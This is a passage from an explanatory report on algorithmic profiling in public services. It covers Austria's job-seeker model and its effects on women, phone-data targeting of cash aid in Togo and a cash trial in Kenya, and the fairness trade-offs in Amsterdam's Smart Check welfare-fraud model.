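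The deduction for women could have given some of them more support. Suppose the reference man had one earlier spell of unemployment, which adds 0.65 points because people with short, repeated spells often find work again. His chance is 68 percent, which puts him in the high group. A woman with the same record has a chance of 65 percent, which puts her in the middle group, where she can get more help. Near the lower cutoff, a deduction has the opposite effect and can keep someone from getting a course.

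At the start of unemployment, far more people were in the high group than in the low group, so the upper cutoff mattered more. Among those with complete records, 39 percent of men were in the high group, 58 percent in the middle group and 3 percent in the low group. For women, the figures were 21, 74 and 5 percent. The lower cutoff mattered much more for people who had been out of work for a long time. A separate rule requiring equal funding for men and women might have protected women at that cutoff, but Allhutter and colleagues report that the service had recently dropped it.

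### The model applied to young people in Vienna

Outsiders could not test the original system because they had neither its data nor its full details. In *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (2025), Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues rebuilt the version for young adults from its published coefficients. They applied it to 678 people under 25 who had registered as unemployed in Vienna in 2014, using a survey linked to official employment records. They kept 30 percent of the sample, about 200 people, for testing.

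The model put 67 percent of the job seekers in the right group. That is a poor result, because a program that put everybody in the middle group would have been right about as often, given that only about a third of the sample found enough work to count as a success.

By the reported rates, roughly six in seven errors involved people who found work by themselves but whom the model had placed in the middle group. These errors would have cost the service money without depriving anyone of help. Errors in the other direction were more harmful. Half of the people in the high group did not find enough work, although the developers had reported that 73 percent of predictions for this group were right.

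The model put about 21 percent of women in the high group but only 2 percent of men. Young women in the sample did find work more often than young men, but only by 9 percentage points. Of the women who did not find enough work, almost one in five would have received less support because the model had put them in the high group, compared with hardly any of the men.

The deduction of 0.14 points for women doesn't contradict this, because it comes from the main model, which covers people with complete work histories. The version for young adults adds 0.20 points for women. A young man with a 63 percent chance would have a 68 percent chance as a woman, enough to move into the high group and lose support. The Vienna results are therefore weak evidence about older women, for whom the main model may well have made the opposite error.

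The target also counts some short-lived jobs as success, since it requires only ninety days of work in seven months. Achterhold and colleagues point out that young women may find work more often because they take more short-term jobs. A model that treats such jobs as proof that somebody needs no help could leave women with worse careers.

Achterhold and colleagues also tried several statistical corrections. One method adjusts the model's decisions separately for men and women so that its error rates become more similar. (The Amsterdam case deals with these rates in detail.)

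| | Original model | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Correct classifications | 67% | 64% |
| Gap between women and men in the high group | 19 points | 2 points |
| People in the high group who did find enough work | 50% | 38% |
| People without enough work whom the model put in the high group | 7% | 11% |

The gap almost disappears, and the researchers consider the loss of accuracy acceptable. But the method closes the gap largely by making more mistakes about men. The reported rates imply that the share of women wrongly placed in the high group fell from about 19 to 13 percent, while the share of men wrongly placed there rose from almost zero to between 9 and 10 percent. More people in total would have missed out on support. A new model trained with a fairness constraint worked better. It was right 66 percent of the time and made this kind of error equally often for men and women, although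 the overall rate of this error was still 13 percent.

All of these comparisons rest on very few people. The original model put only about 20 of the 200 test subjects in the high group, almost all of them women, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The study also did not test how the model treats migrants or people with health problems.

### Better predictions or more places

An employment service that is unhappy with such a model can improve it or hire more caseworkers to help more people. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025), by Unai Fischer-Abaigar, Christoph Kern and Juan Carlos Perdomo, compares these options using a mathematical model and German administrative data on long-term unemployment. It measures success by the share of the worst-off people whom a programme reaches.

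Their model suggests that better prediction is most valuable when a service can predict almost nothing or already predicts almost perfectly. Between these extremes, extra capacity usually helps more.

To illustrate the difference, suppose outcomes are normally distributed and a service can help 10 percent of job seekers. It wants to reach the 10 percent with the worst prospects, and its model explains 20 percent of the variation in outcomes.

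| Capacity | Variation explained | Share of the worst-off reached |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 29% |
| 10% | 25% | 32% |
| 15% | 20% | 39% |
| 10% | 36% | 39% |

Helping another 5 percent of job seekers reaches as many of the worst-off as improving the forecast so that it explains 36 percent of the variation instead of 20. Forecasts of unemployment rarely improve that much. But the extra places cost money every year, while a better model may be a one-time expense, so a service would have to compare the costs.

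Austria's plan had a different goal, since it directed money away from the people with the worst prospects. The main question for that plan was how much each group gained from support, and neither a more accurate forecast nor more caseworkers would have answered it.

### Five years in court

The legal dispute was about whether the model or the caseworker made the decision. European data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and Austria's data protection authority argued that the model lacked a legal basis and would influence caseworkers too strongly. The Federal Administrative Court sided with the employment service in December 2020. Three years later, a higher court overturned that judgment and ordered a new one. The European Court of Justice had just ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that a score can count as an automated decision if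 it plays a decisive role in what happens next.

The Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the service on 1 September 2025, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). Caseworkers had to interview each person before assessing their chances, and they could correct the model's result, which the software could not undo. PPC Land quotes the court as finding that the caseworkers' part was "not merely formal, but rather substantive in nature".

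The model was lawful because caseworkers were free not to follow it, but it could serve its original purpose of shifting money to the middle group only if they usually did. Evidence from other countries on whether caseworkers follow such tools is mixed. Allhutter and colleagues report that Polish caseworkers hardly ever changed the category their system suggested, while Eppel and colleagues cite a large Swiss experiment in which a similar tool made no significant difference to what caseworkers did.

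The court did not rule on whether the middle group was the right one to spend money on. The data protection authority could still file an extraordinary appeal, but it would concern a system that no longer exists. The ban had also covered storing the data, so the service deleted everything in autumn 2020, losing work worth about €2.5 million, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. Johannes Kopf, who heads the service, said after the ruling that it would not revive the model and that anyone building one now would probably use AI instead of regression.

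## Choosing who receives cash aid in Togo and Kenya

Cash programmes in poor countries usually aim at the poorest people, unlike Austria's employment service, which wanted to concentrate its money on people with middling job prospects. Governments in poor countries often don't know who the poorest are, because many people farm for themselves or work informally and no office records their income. In 2020 Togo, a West African country of about eight million people, used satellite images and phone records to estimate who was poorest, and paid those people emergency aid. The method missed about half of the poor, but most available alternatives missed more.

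A large experiment in Kenya casts doubt on the goal of targeting the poorest households. Cash raised consumption more in households that were somewhat better off, so a planner would have to favour the poor very strongly to choose to pay only the poorest.

### From survey to payment

Togo launched the programme, Novissi, on 8 April 2020, shortly after its first Covid-19 cases. The government had no register of poor households, and its last census, from 2011, did not record wealth. But it had a recent voter register that listed people's homes and occupations, so it began by paying informal workers in and around the capital, Lomé. Women received about $22.50 a month and men $20 through mobile money, a service for storing and sending money by phone. This first phase reached about 510,000 people.

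Later that year the government and the charity GiveDirectly set out to reach the rural poor. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, describe the system they helped to build:

1. Choose the areas. An existing model had estimated the wealth of every 2.4-kilometre square in the country from satellite images. The researchers averaged these estimates for each of Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest districts, and the programme covered the poorest 100.
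2. Survey some residents. In September 2020 interviewers phoned people in these areas and asked 8,915 of them about their households and possessions.
3. Estimate their consumption. Measuring consumption properly takes questions on more than 200 items, too many for a phone call. The researchers instead used a proxy means test, a formula that estimates consumption from a few easily observed facts. They had fitted this one, which uses 12 facts, to an earlier survey carried out in person.
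4. Train a model. The two phone companies supplied records of calls, texts, data use and mobile money. A program learned which of roughly a thousand features of phone use, such as calls at night, went with low estimated consumption.
5. Score everyone. The model then predicted the consumption of every subscriber, including those whom nobody had interviewed.
6. Set the cutoff. There was enough money for 29 percent of the people who registered, so the programme paid those with the lowest scores.

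The phone score is a proxy for the result of a proxy means test, which is itself a proxy for consumption. The test explained 48 percent of the variation in consumption nationwide. In the rural survey, the phone score had a correlation of 0.41 with the test result, so it explained about 17 percent of the variation in that result. Much of this came from geography, since a model that used only the locations of people's calls reached a correlation of 0.35.

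### Who missed out

Aiken and colleagues compared the method with others by exclusion error, the share of poor people who get nothing, and inclusion error, the share of recipients who are not poor. They defined the poorest 29 percent as poor and simulated giving aid to 29 percent. The two errors are then equal, because for every poor person left out, someone who isn't poor receives aid.

| Who gets the aid | Error in the rural programme | Error in a simulated national programme |
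|---|---|---|
| People with the lowest phone scores | 53% | 50% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| People who spend least on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Informal workers, as in Lomé | 78% | 76% |
| Farm workers, the poorest occupation | 59% | 48% |
| People with the lowest results on a proxy means test | not tested | 37% |
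| People chosen at random | 70% | 71% |

Of every 1,000 phone users in the rural survey, 290 counted as poor. Selecting recipients by phone score would reach 136 of them, compared with 113 for targeting the poorest prefectures, the better of the two geographic methods, and 87 for choosing at random. The phone score's gain over random choice was therefore almost twice that of prefecture targeting.

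The main published claim is that phone data cut exclusion errors by 4 to 21 percent compared with geographic targeting. The 4 percent figure is the fall in the error rate from 52 to 50 percent in the national simulation, and the 21 percent figure is the fall from 67 to 53 percent in the rural programme. Nationally, giving the aid to farm workers would have done slightly better than using the phone score. The score was most useful in the poorest cantons, where district and occupation are less useful for identifying who is worst off.

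A complete register of households would have been better still. Exclusion errors were 9 percent higher with the phone score than with an index of possessions, and 35 percent higher than with a proxy means test. But Togo had no such register, and real registers go out of date. The simulated proxy means test was also unusually accurate because the researchers fitted it to the same survey they used to evaluate it.

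The rural results also need caution because they treat the proxy means test, itself an estimate, as the truth. An error of 53 percent means the score disagreed with that estimate 53 percent of the time. The national simulation is the sounder test because it used measured consumption, and in it the score had a small advantage over geographic targeting.

Phone data may work best as a supplement to surveys. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review of the field, compares results on a scale where random choice scores 0.5 and perfect targeting scores 1. Targeting with phone data scored 0.70 in rural Togo, while a method that combined phone and survey data scored 0.78 in Afghanistan.

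### What a dollar is worth

Counting errors treats all poor people alike. It gives no extra credit for reaching someone who lives on 50 cents a day instead of $1.10. Aiken and colleagues therefore also calculated total welfare, using a formula in which money is worth less the more a person already has:

W = sum over everyone of (y + b)^(1 − ρ) / (1 − ρ),

where y is a person's consumption, b the payment and ρ (rho) the aversion to inequality. They set ρ at 3, which makes each person's contribution −1 / (2 × (y + b)²). At ρ = 1 the formula uses the logarithm instead.

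Suppose household A lives on $1 a day and household B on $2. With ρ = 3, an extra 50 cents a day for A raises W by 0.28, from −0.50 to −0.22. The same 50 cents for B raises it by only 0.045, about a sixth as much.

If every method hands out the same sum, they differ in welfare only because of ρ. At ρ = 0, a dollar is worth the same to everybody, so every way of distributing Novissi's $4 million, including random choice, would score equally.

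The choice of ρ matters even more when the money has a larger effect on some households than on others. Suppose a grant would raise A's consumption by 40 cents a day but B's by $1, because B has a business to invest in. The gains in W are:

| ρ | Grant to A | Grant to B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 1.00 | B |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.41 | B |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.17 | A |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.07 | A |

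Gains are comparable only within the same row. The ranking reverses at a ρ of about 1.25. People who disagree about whether A or B should get the grant may agree completely about what it would do.

### The case for paying everyone

A government that can identify only half of the poor might do better to pay everybody. It wouldn't have to study phone records, and no poor person who registered would miss out because of a bad score. But each payment would be smaller. Novissi's rural budget was enough to pay all 154,238 people who registered only $26 each, or 29 percent of them about $89 each.

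In the simulations, every method of targeting beat universal payment, provided it paid the right share of people. The example of the two households shows why even an inaccurate method can do so. With ρ = 3 and 10 cents a day to give away, a model only has to pick the poorer household 54 percent of the time to do better than an equal split. With 50 cents, it has to be right 69 percent of the time, because each extra cent does a household less good than the one before. Universal payment therefore becomes more attractive as budgets grow.

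The simulations also leave out some drawbacks of targeting aid, including the cost of the survey and data work, the loss of privacy, and the resentment people may feel when a neighbour gets money for reasons nobody can explain.

### Phones, consent and old data

The score could not help people without a phone. In the survey of 2018 and 2019, 71 percent of men in rural areas owned a phone, compared with only 33 percent of women. Households that gave the interviewers a phone number consumed $2.56 per person a day, against $1.75 for those that did not. The researchers found that using the score did not systematically exclude women, but they tested it only on households with active phones, so the test could not detect the largest disadvantage women faced, which was that fewer of them owned phones.

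The programme paid through mobile money to avoid personal contact during the pandemic, so any other way of choosing recipients would have excluded the same people. The blame for excluding them therefore lies mostly with the decision to pay by phone rather than with the algorithm. However, several people could register through one phone if each had their own SIM card, and 77 percent of rural households had at least one phone.

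Registration excluded more people than the score did. About 40 percent of voters in the eligible cantons tried to register, and 72 percent of those succeeded, after four attempts on average, so about 29 percent of voters registered. Among poor people who registered, the score correctly identified 61 percent. If the poor registered at the same rate as everyone else, fewer than one in five of them received the money.

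The handling of consent is harder to defend. The researchers asked survey respondents for permission before linking their answers to their phone records, but the model then scored every subscriber on both networks. *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy* (2024) notes that the mobile-money records include the phone numbers of sender and recipient, the amount and both balances. Aiken and colleagues replaced phone numbers with codes, but acknowledged that it is often still possible to identify some of the people in such data. The best argument for going ahead was that the government had neither the time nor the money to build a register in the middle of the pandemic, though this argument weakens once the emergency is over.

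Scores also become outdated quickly. When the model and phone records were about 18 months old, the share of recipients who were poor fell by five to seven percentage points, erasing nearly all of the score's advantage over geographic targeting. About a fifth of the phone numbers in the 2020 survey had not been on the networks in 2019. A government that wants to reuse the method has to pay for new surveys, which makes it less appealing.

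### Need against effect in Kenya

The Togo formula assumes that a payment raises everyone's consumption by exactly the amount paid, which rules out any conflict between need and benefit. *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with a randomised trial.

Egger, Haushofer and colleagues had run the trial in 653 villages in rural Kenya, choosing at random which villages got the money. GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 to each of more than 10,500 households with thatched roofs, which it used as a simple test of poverty. The grant equalled three-quarters of an average household's yearly spending. Paul Niehaus co-founded the charity, but the results do little to support its way of choosing recipients.

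In a working paper, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022) used data collected before any payments on 4,749 eligible households. The data covered 16 facts about each household, such as the number of members and whether they owned livestock. One model predicted how much a household would consume per person without the grant. Another compared similar households in villages with and without payments to predict how much the grant would raise a household's total consumption. The researchers never used a household's own results to make its predictions. They then marked the half of households with the lowest predicted consumption per person and the half with the largest predicted effect.

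Only 26 percent of the poorest half were also in the half with the largest effect. If need and effect were unrelated, the figure would be 50 percent.

| | Poorest half | Half with the largest predicted effect |
|---|---|---|
| Measured effect on yearly household consumption | $247 | $405 |
| Average number of people in the household | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Households headed by a woman | 43% | 20% |
| Households where the respondent was a widow | 36% | 12% |

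The effects are measured in dollars adjusted for Kenyan prices. Without the grant, people in the poorest half consumed 45 percent less than people in the other group. Choosing recipients by the grant's effect would therefore move money from small, poor households, many headed by widows, to large families with children.

Household size explains part of the conflict. Every household got the same sum, so larger families received less per person. The gain divided by average household size was about $83 a person in the poorest half and $67 in the other group. A planner who adds up benefits still prefers the large families, because more people share in the gain. The trial did not test a grant that rose with family size, which might have produced a different pattern.

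The evidence on poverty is also firmer than the evidence on effects. With a different method of predicting poverty, the difference in effect between the two groups was $132, with a margin of error that included zero. Ordinary regression, the usual tool for proxy means tests, predicted effects poorly. For the half it ranked highest, it predicted an effect of $821, but the measured effect was $351, barely more than in the half it ranked as poorest. An agency would need a large trial and a suitable method before it could choose people by effect.

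To see whom a planner should pay, the researchers used a welfare function in which an extra dollar for someone who consumes y dollars a year has a weight of e^(−αy). A higher α means more concern for the poor. The planner can pay half of the households:

| α | Weight of a dollar at $500 a year, relative to $900 | Share of the poorest half who get paid | Share of the largest-effect half who get paid |
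|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 26% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 1.5 | 54% | 68% |
| 0.0075 | 20 | 91% | 35% |
| 0.015 | 403 | 96% | 29% |

A laboratory in Nairobi measured people's attitudes to risk and found an α of about 0.001. A planner with that value would choose recipients by a mixture of poverty and effect, with somewhat more weight on effect. To pay almost only the poorest, a planner would have to value a dollar at least 20 times as highly for a person on $500 as for a person on $900. Haushofer and colleagues call such preferences "extremely redistributive", which seems accurate.

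The Togo formula gives a similar answer. With ρ = 2, the planner would pay 53 percent of the poorest half and 68 percent of the half for whom aid has the largest effect. With ρ = 4, the figures are 64 and 59 percent. For these calculations, the researchers raised everyone's consumption by a fixed amount, which makes the formula less sensitive to extreme poverty. The Togo evaluation used ρ = 3, between these two values, so even under its assumptions a Kenyan planner would not simply pay the poorest.

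Togo may well have chosen the right people. A $1,000 grant is large enough to start a business or buy livestock, while Novissi paid around $20 a month to people whom a lockdown had kept from working. The conflict in Kenya also disappeared when the outcome was food security, measured mainly by skipped meals and going to bed hungry. The poorest gained at least as much on that measure as the households with the largest predicted effects. Need is probably still the better guide to who should receive emergency money for food.

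Haushofer and colleagues also warn that paying the households that gain most from cash could deepen existing inequalities, since widows and households with few working adults gained less. These households may need longer or different support. They may also benefit from their neighbours' spending. Egger and colleagues estimated that each dollar of grants raised local economic activity by $2.50, with large benefits for households that received nothing. The later study found no reliable evidence that some kinds of household gained more than others from their neighbours' grants, but it could not test which recipients' grants helped their neighbours most.

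### More data, more recipients or larger payments

A government with extra money for a cash programme can spend it on better data, more recipients or larger payments. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues compared these options using a 2015 survey of 4,694 households in Ethiopia. They assumed that surveying a household for a proxy means test costs $13 and that each recipient gets $100 a year, about 8 percent of an average household's consumption. (Both amounts are adjusted for local prices.) They started with a typical programme that has data on 20 percent of households and pays 5 percent of all households. In a country of 27.3 million households, this would cost about $71 million for surveys and $137 million for payments.

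If the goal is to reach as many households below the poverty line as possible, the typical programme has about the right balance between surveying households and paying them. Paying another 1 percent of households does far more good than surveying another 1 percent, but it also costs about eight times as much. As the budget grows, the government should expand both together.

If the government instead uses the Togo formula with ρ = 3, it should move money from payments to surveys, and a new programme should spend much of its initial budget on data. The formula rewards finding the very poorest, and the model treats any household without survey data as average, however poor it is. German employment services faced a similar choice between better predictions and more programme places, but in Ethiopia the better choice depends on how the planner values a dollar.

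The case for more data is weaker than it looks, because ρ = 3 gives a few very poor households most of the weight. A dollar for someone on 50 cents a day counts 216 times as much as a dollar for someone on $3. If some of the lowest figures in the survey are mistakes, the model will overstate what better targeting can achieve. But an agency can use the same survey for several years, which would make data cheaper than the model assumes.

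Under the same formula, the typical programme should also give larger payments to fewer people. At low budgets, the best policy is a large payment to a small group. Above a certain budget, the best policy switches abruptly to smaller payments for many more people. This jump disappears when the planner can also change how much data to collect.

Payments can vary in size. Aiken and colleagues expected that paying poorer people more would substantially increase total welfare, but considered it much harder to carry out. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) proposes learning the size of each payment directly from the goal of reducing poverty, instead of predicting average consumption and applying a cutoff. Suppose the poverty line is $3 a day. Among households with one set of survey answers, half live on $1.50 and half on $5, so their average is $3.25. Households with another set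 of answers all live on $2.90. A cutoff at the poverty line pays only the second group, who are 10 cents short, and misses the households on $1.50. A rule that minimises the total shortfall would give the second group just those 10 cents and spend the rest on the first group, even though half of its households are not poor.

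## Equalising wrongful investigations of welfare applicants in Amsterdam

While Togo used a model to decide whom to pay, the city of Amsterdam built one, called Smart Check, to predict which welfare applications needed investigation. Any such model will flag some people who have done nothing wrong. The city wanted Smart Check to be accurate, but also to spread these mistakes equally across groups, such as men and women or Dutch and foreign nationals.

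In tests, the city removed most of the model's bias against people with foreign nationalities. In a pilot in mid-2023, the model was instead biased against Dutch nationals and women, and the city cancelled the project that November.

### From application to investigation

When somebody applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators, who may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. Payments can be delayed in the meantime. Investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted a model to do the caseworker's first check, so that the city could investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of them. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year.

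The city was cautious because of a national scandal over childcare benefits. The authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or migrants' children.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by an investigative newsroom that analysed the model, and the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* describe how it worked:

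1. Smart Check took 15 features of each application, such as earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided obvious proxies for them, such as postcodes.
2. An "explainable boosting machine" turned the features into a risk score. This type of model works out a separate contribution for each feature and adds them up, so staff can see what raised a person's score.
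3. The model flagged every application with a score above 0.56.
4. One employee checked whether a flagged application really needed investigating, a second investigated it, and a third decided on the benefit.

The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, which staff had labelled "investigation-worthy" or not. Its target variable was therefore the staff's judgement, which the city admitted was partly subjective. Below, "faulty" means that staff judged an application investigation-worthy, and "sound" means that they did not.

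The city was unusually open. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists sent their tests to officials, who ran them on the real data and returned the totals. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results, so small differences in the figures deserve little weight.

### Four ways to count mistakes

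A false positive is a sound application that the model flags. The first version of Smart Check produced these figures for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants:

| Measure | What it asks | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging rate | What share of the group does the model flag? | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate (FDR) | Of the people it flags, what share have sound applications? | 39.60% | 33.33% |
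| False positive share | What share of the whole group does it wrongly flag? | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | Of the people with sound applications, what share does it flag? | 25.86% | 43.88% |

The model appeared biased against non-Dutch applicants on three of the measures, but against Dutch applicants on the false discovery rate, because flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be mistakes.

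The city chose to equalise the false positive share. A decision tree in the City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) leads to this choice. A team that cares more about errors than about how many people the model selects from each group must first decide whether it trusts its labels. If it does, it asks whether the model is used to punish people or to help them. If the model is used to punish, the team chooses whether to compare the proportion of people wrongly flagged among everyone in each group (false positive share), among those flagged (false discovery rate) or among those who should have been left alone (false positive rate). The city argued that the false discovery rate was mostly about efficiency, while the false positive share showed how the harm of needless investigations was spread.

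The false positive share is also easier to calculate, because the city only needs to check the people the model flags and know the size of each group. The false positive rate requires knowing how many unflagged applications were sound, which means investigating people whom nobody suspects.

But equalising the share of each group that is wrongly flagged doesn't limit the number of mistakes. A model that wrongly flagged 30 percent of every group would pass the city's test, while one that wrongly flagged 5 percent of one group and 7 percent of another would fail, even though both groups would be better off under the second. The test makes sense only together with a limit on the total number of wrongful flags.

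### Why the measures conflict

The four figures are enough to work out each group's base rate, p, the share of its applications that were faulty. The false positive share equals (1 − p) × FPR, so for Dutch applicants 1 − p = 13.70 / 25.86 = 0.53, and p is about 47 percent. For non-Dutch applicants it is about 60 percent. Out of 1,000 people in each group:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty applications | 470 | 597 |
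| Faulty applications flagged | 209 | 354 |
| Sound applications | 530 | 403 |
| Sound applications flagged | 137 | 177 |

The model's true positive rate (TPR), the share of faulty applications it flagged, was 44 percent for Dutch applicants and 59 percent for non-Dutch applicants.

These quantities are linked. The number of correct flags is proportional to p × TPR. Multiplying by FDR / (1 − FDR), the number of wrong flags for each correct one, gives the wrong flags, and dividing by 1 − p gives the false positive rate:

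FPR = p / (1 − p) × FDR / (1 − FDR) × TPR.

For Dutch applicants this is 0.888 × 0.656 × 0.444 = 0.259, and for non-Dutch applicants it is 1.482 × 0.5 × 0.592 = 0.439. Both match the reported rates.

The first factor depends only on the base rate and is 1.67 times as large for non-Dutch applicants. If the city had equalised both the false discovery rate and the true positive rate across the two groups, it would still have flagged sound applications from non-Dutch people at 1.67 times the rate of those from Dutch people.

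*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used this equation to explain a dispute over COMPAS, an American tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica journalists had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have been rated high-risk. The company behind the tool replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Both were right, because the recorded reoffending rates differed, at 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for White ones.

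If two groups have different base rates, and a model flags some people correctly and some wrongly in each group, then the false discovery rate, the true positive rate and the false positive rate cannot all be equal across the groups. People often summarise the second condition as "imperfect prediction", which is slightly too broad, because a model that missed many faulty applications but never flagged a sound one could still equalise all three rates.

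*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar theorem for scores rather than yes-or-no flags. The theorem concerns three conditions. Scores must be calibrated, so that in each group, 30 percent of the people who score 0.3, for example, have the predicted property. The average score of people who have the property must be the same in each group, and so must the average score of people who lack it. All three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the prediction is perfect.

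The city's own measure, the false positive share, conflicts with the false positive rate even more directly. The share is (1 − p) × FPR, so groups with different base rates cannot be equal on both measures unless there are no false positives. If Smart Check had wrongly flagged 15 percent of all applicants in each group, it would have flagged 28 percent of the Dutch applicants with sound applications and 37 percent of the non-Dutch ones, so non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong would still have been more likely to be flagged.

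### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out perfect equality on every measure, but a model that is unequal on all of them can still improve on several at once. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the conflict when it compares it to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias by one definition "will always result in increased bias according to another definition".

A crude change to the first model proves the point. Suppose the city had dropped one in five of the non-Dutch flags at random:

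| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Non-Dutch after dropping one flag in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging rate | 34.6% | 53.0% | 42.4% |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% | 14.1% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% | 35.1% |
| True positive rate | 44.4% | 59.2% | 47.4% |

The gap in the false discovery rate stays the same, and every other gap shrinks. The city could hardly have adopted this rule, because it treats people differently by nationality and discards correct flags, but it shows that narrowing the gap on one measure need not widen it on another.

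In practice, equalising wrongful investigations often has a downside. If the city had instead raised the cutoff for non-Dutch applicants, it would first have stopped flagging the least suspicious of them. The remaining flags would have been correct more often, so the false discovery rate for non-Dutch applicants would have fallen even further below the Dutch rate.

Approximate equality is also much easier to reach than exact equality. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, allowed each measure to differ by up to five percentage points between groups. They found many possible solutions when base rates differed by up to 10 points, and in some cases up to 20, especially if the rates were close to 50 percent. The gap in Amsterdam's figures is 13 points, and both rates are fairly close to 50. A model with these results, for example, would satisfy the equation:

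| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| False discovery rate | 40% | 35% |
| True positive rate | 35% | 32% |
| False positive rate | 21% | 26% |
| False positive share | 11% | 10% |

It would also flag fewer people than the first version of Smart Check.

In 29 of 32 cases using real data, Bell and colleagues found a group of people whose selection would meet the three fairness limits. But they picked these people using the actual outcomes, which a model does not have when it makes its predictions. The tests therefore don't show that a model can learn to make a fair selection, even where one exists.

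### Reweighting the past

The city tested its first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged applications, without consequences for the applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were 30 percent more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one, and men were 14 percent more likely than women.

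The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few agencies do before introducing a model. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. An invented example shows how this works. Suppose the records contain 100 people with a Western nationality, 47 of whom had faulty applications, and 100 with a non-Western nationality, 60 of whom did. The average is 53.5, so the weights are:

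| | Faulty | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| Western | 53.5 / 47 = 1.14 | 46.5 / 53 = 0.88 |
| Non-Western | 53.5 / 60 = 0.89 | 46.5 / 40 = 1.16 |

In the weighted data, both groups have the same base rate, so a feature that is common among people with a non-Western nationality no longer raises the score merely because that group had more faulty applications.

In tests, the method made the false positive share almost the same for Western and non-Western nationalities. By the city's own tests, the model was also 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in the false discovery rate grew substantially. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and that gap widened too. The city had not compared results for applicants with and without children.

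Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that treating migrants equally overall would not guarantee equal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in a particular neighbourhood. Bell and colleagues' mathematics supports him, since the largest difference in base rates can only stay the same or grow when groups are divided further. Dividing groups also leaves fewer people in each, so any bias against them is harder to detect.

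### The pilot

In the pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the reweighted model, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. Women were 22 percent more likely to be wrongly flagged than men, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than other applicants. The model was supposed to reduce the number of investigations but increased it, and it was barely better than caseworkers at finding faulty applications.

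The reversal of the bias is less certain than it sounds. Whether chance could explain the gap between men and women depends on how many people the model wrongly flagged. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and 80 of the men were wrongly flagged, a 22 percent difference would mean that about 98 women were too. Chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in seven. With twice as many mistakes and the same percentage difference, chance would be a much less likely explanation. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating, and he wanted another year of testing.

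Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the project instead. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consulting firm Deloitte.

Bias remained after Smart Check was cancelled because the city went back to its caseworkers, who, according to its own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. The promised report on their biases has been postponed several times. The Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as out of use, but in September 2025 its entry still gave fairer treatment and better detection as advantages, although the pilot had contradicted both.

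### Training on people already under suspicion

Investigations rose because the model was trained on people already under suspicion. More than half of the cases in its training data were faulty, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of the people on welfare, so the model overestimated how many ordinary applicants had something wrong with their applications.

As a rough calculation, suppose half of the training cases were faulty but only 7 percent of new applications are, and that faulty and sound applications otherwise resemble those in the training data. A score of 0.56 then means a 9 percent chance that the application is faulty. The city would have needed a cutoff of about 0.94 to flag people only when that chance was above 56 percent. Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the cutoff was too low and that raising it would have been easy.

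The shift also changes the fairness problem. Base rates of 47 and 60 percent make the choice between the false positive share and the false positive rate look important. If the true rates were 2 and 4 percent, a model that wrongly flagged 5 percent of all applications in each group would have false positive rates of 5.1 and 5.2 percent, so the two measures would hardly differ. But the conflict with the false discovery rate would remain. If the model caught half of the faulty applications in each group and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the sound ones, 83 percent of flags would be mistakes in the first group and 71 percent in the second.

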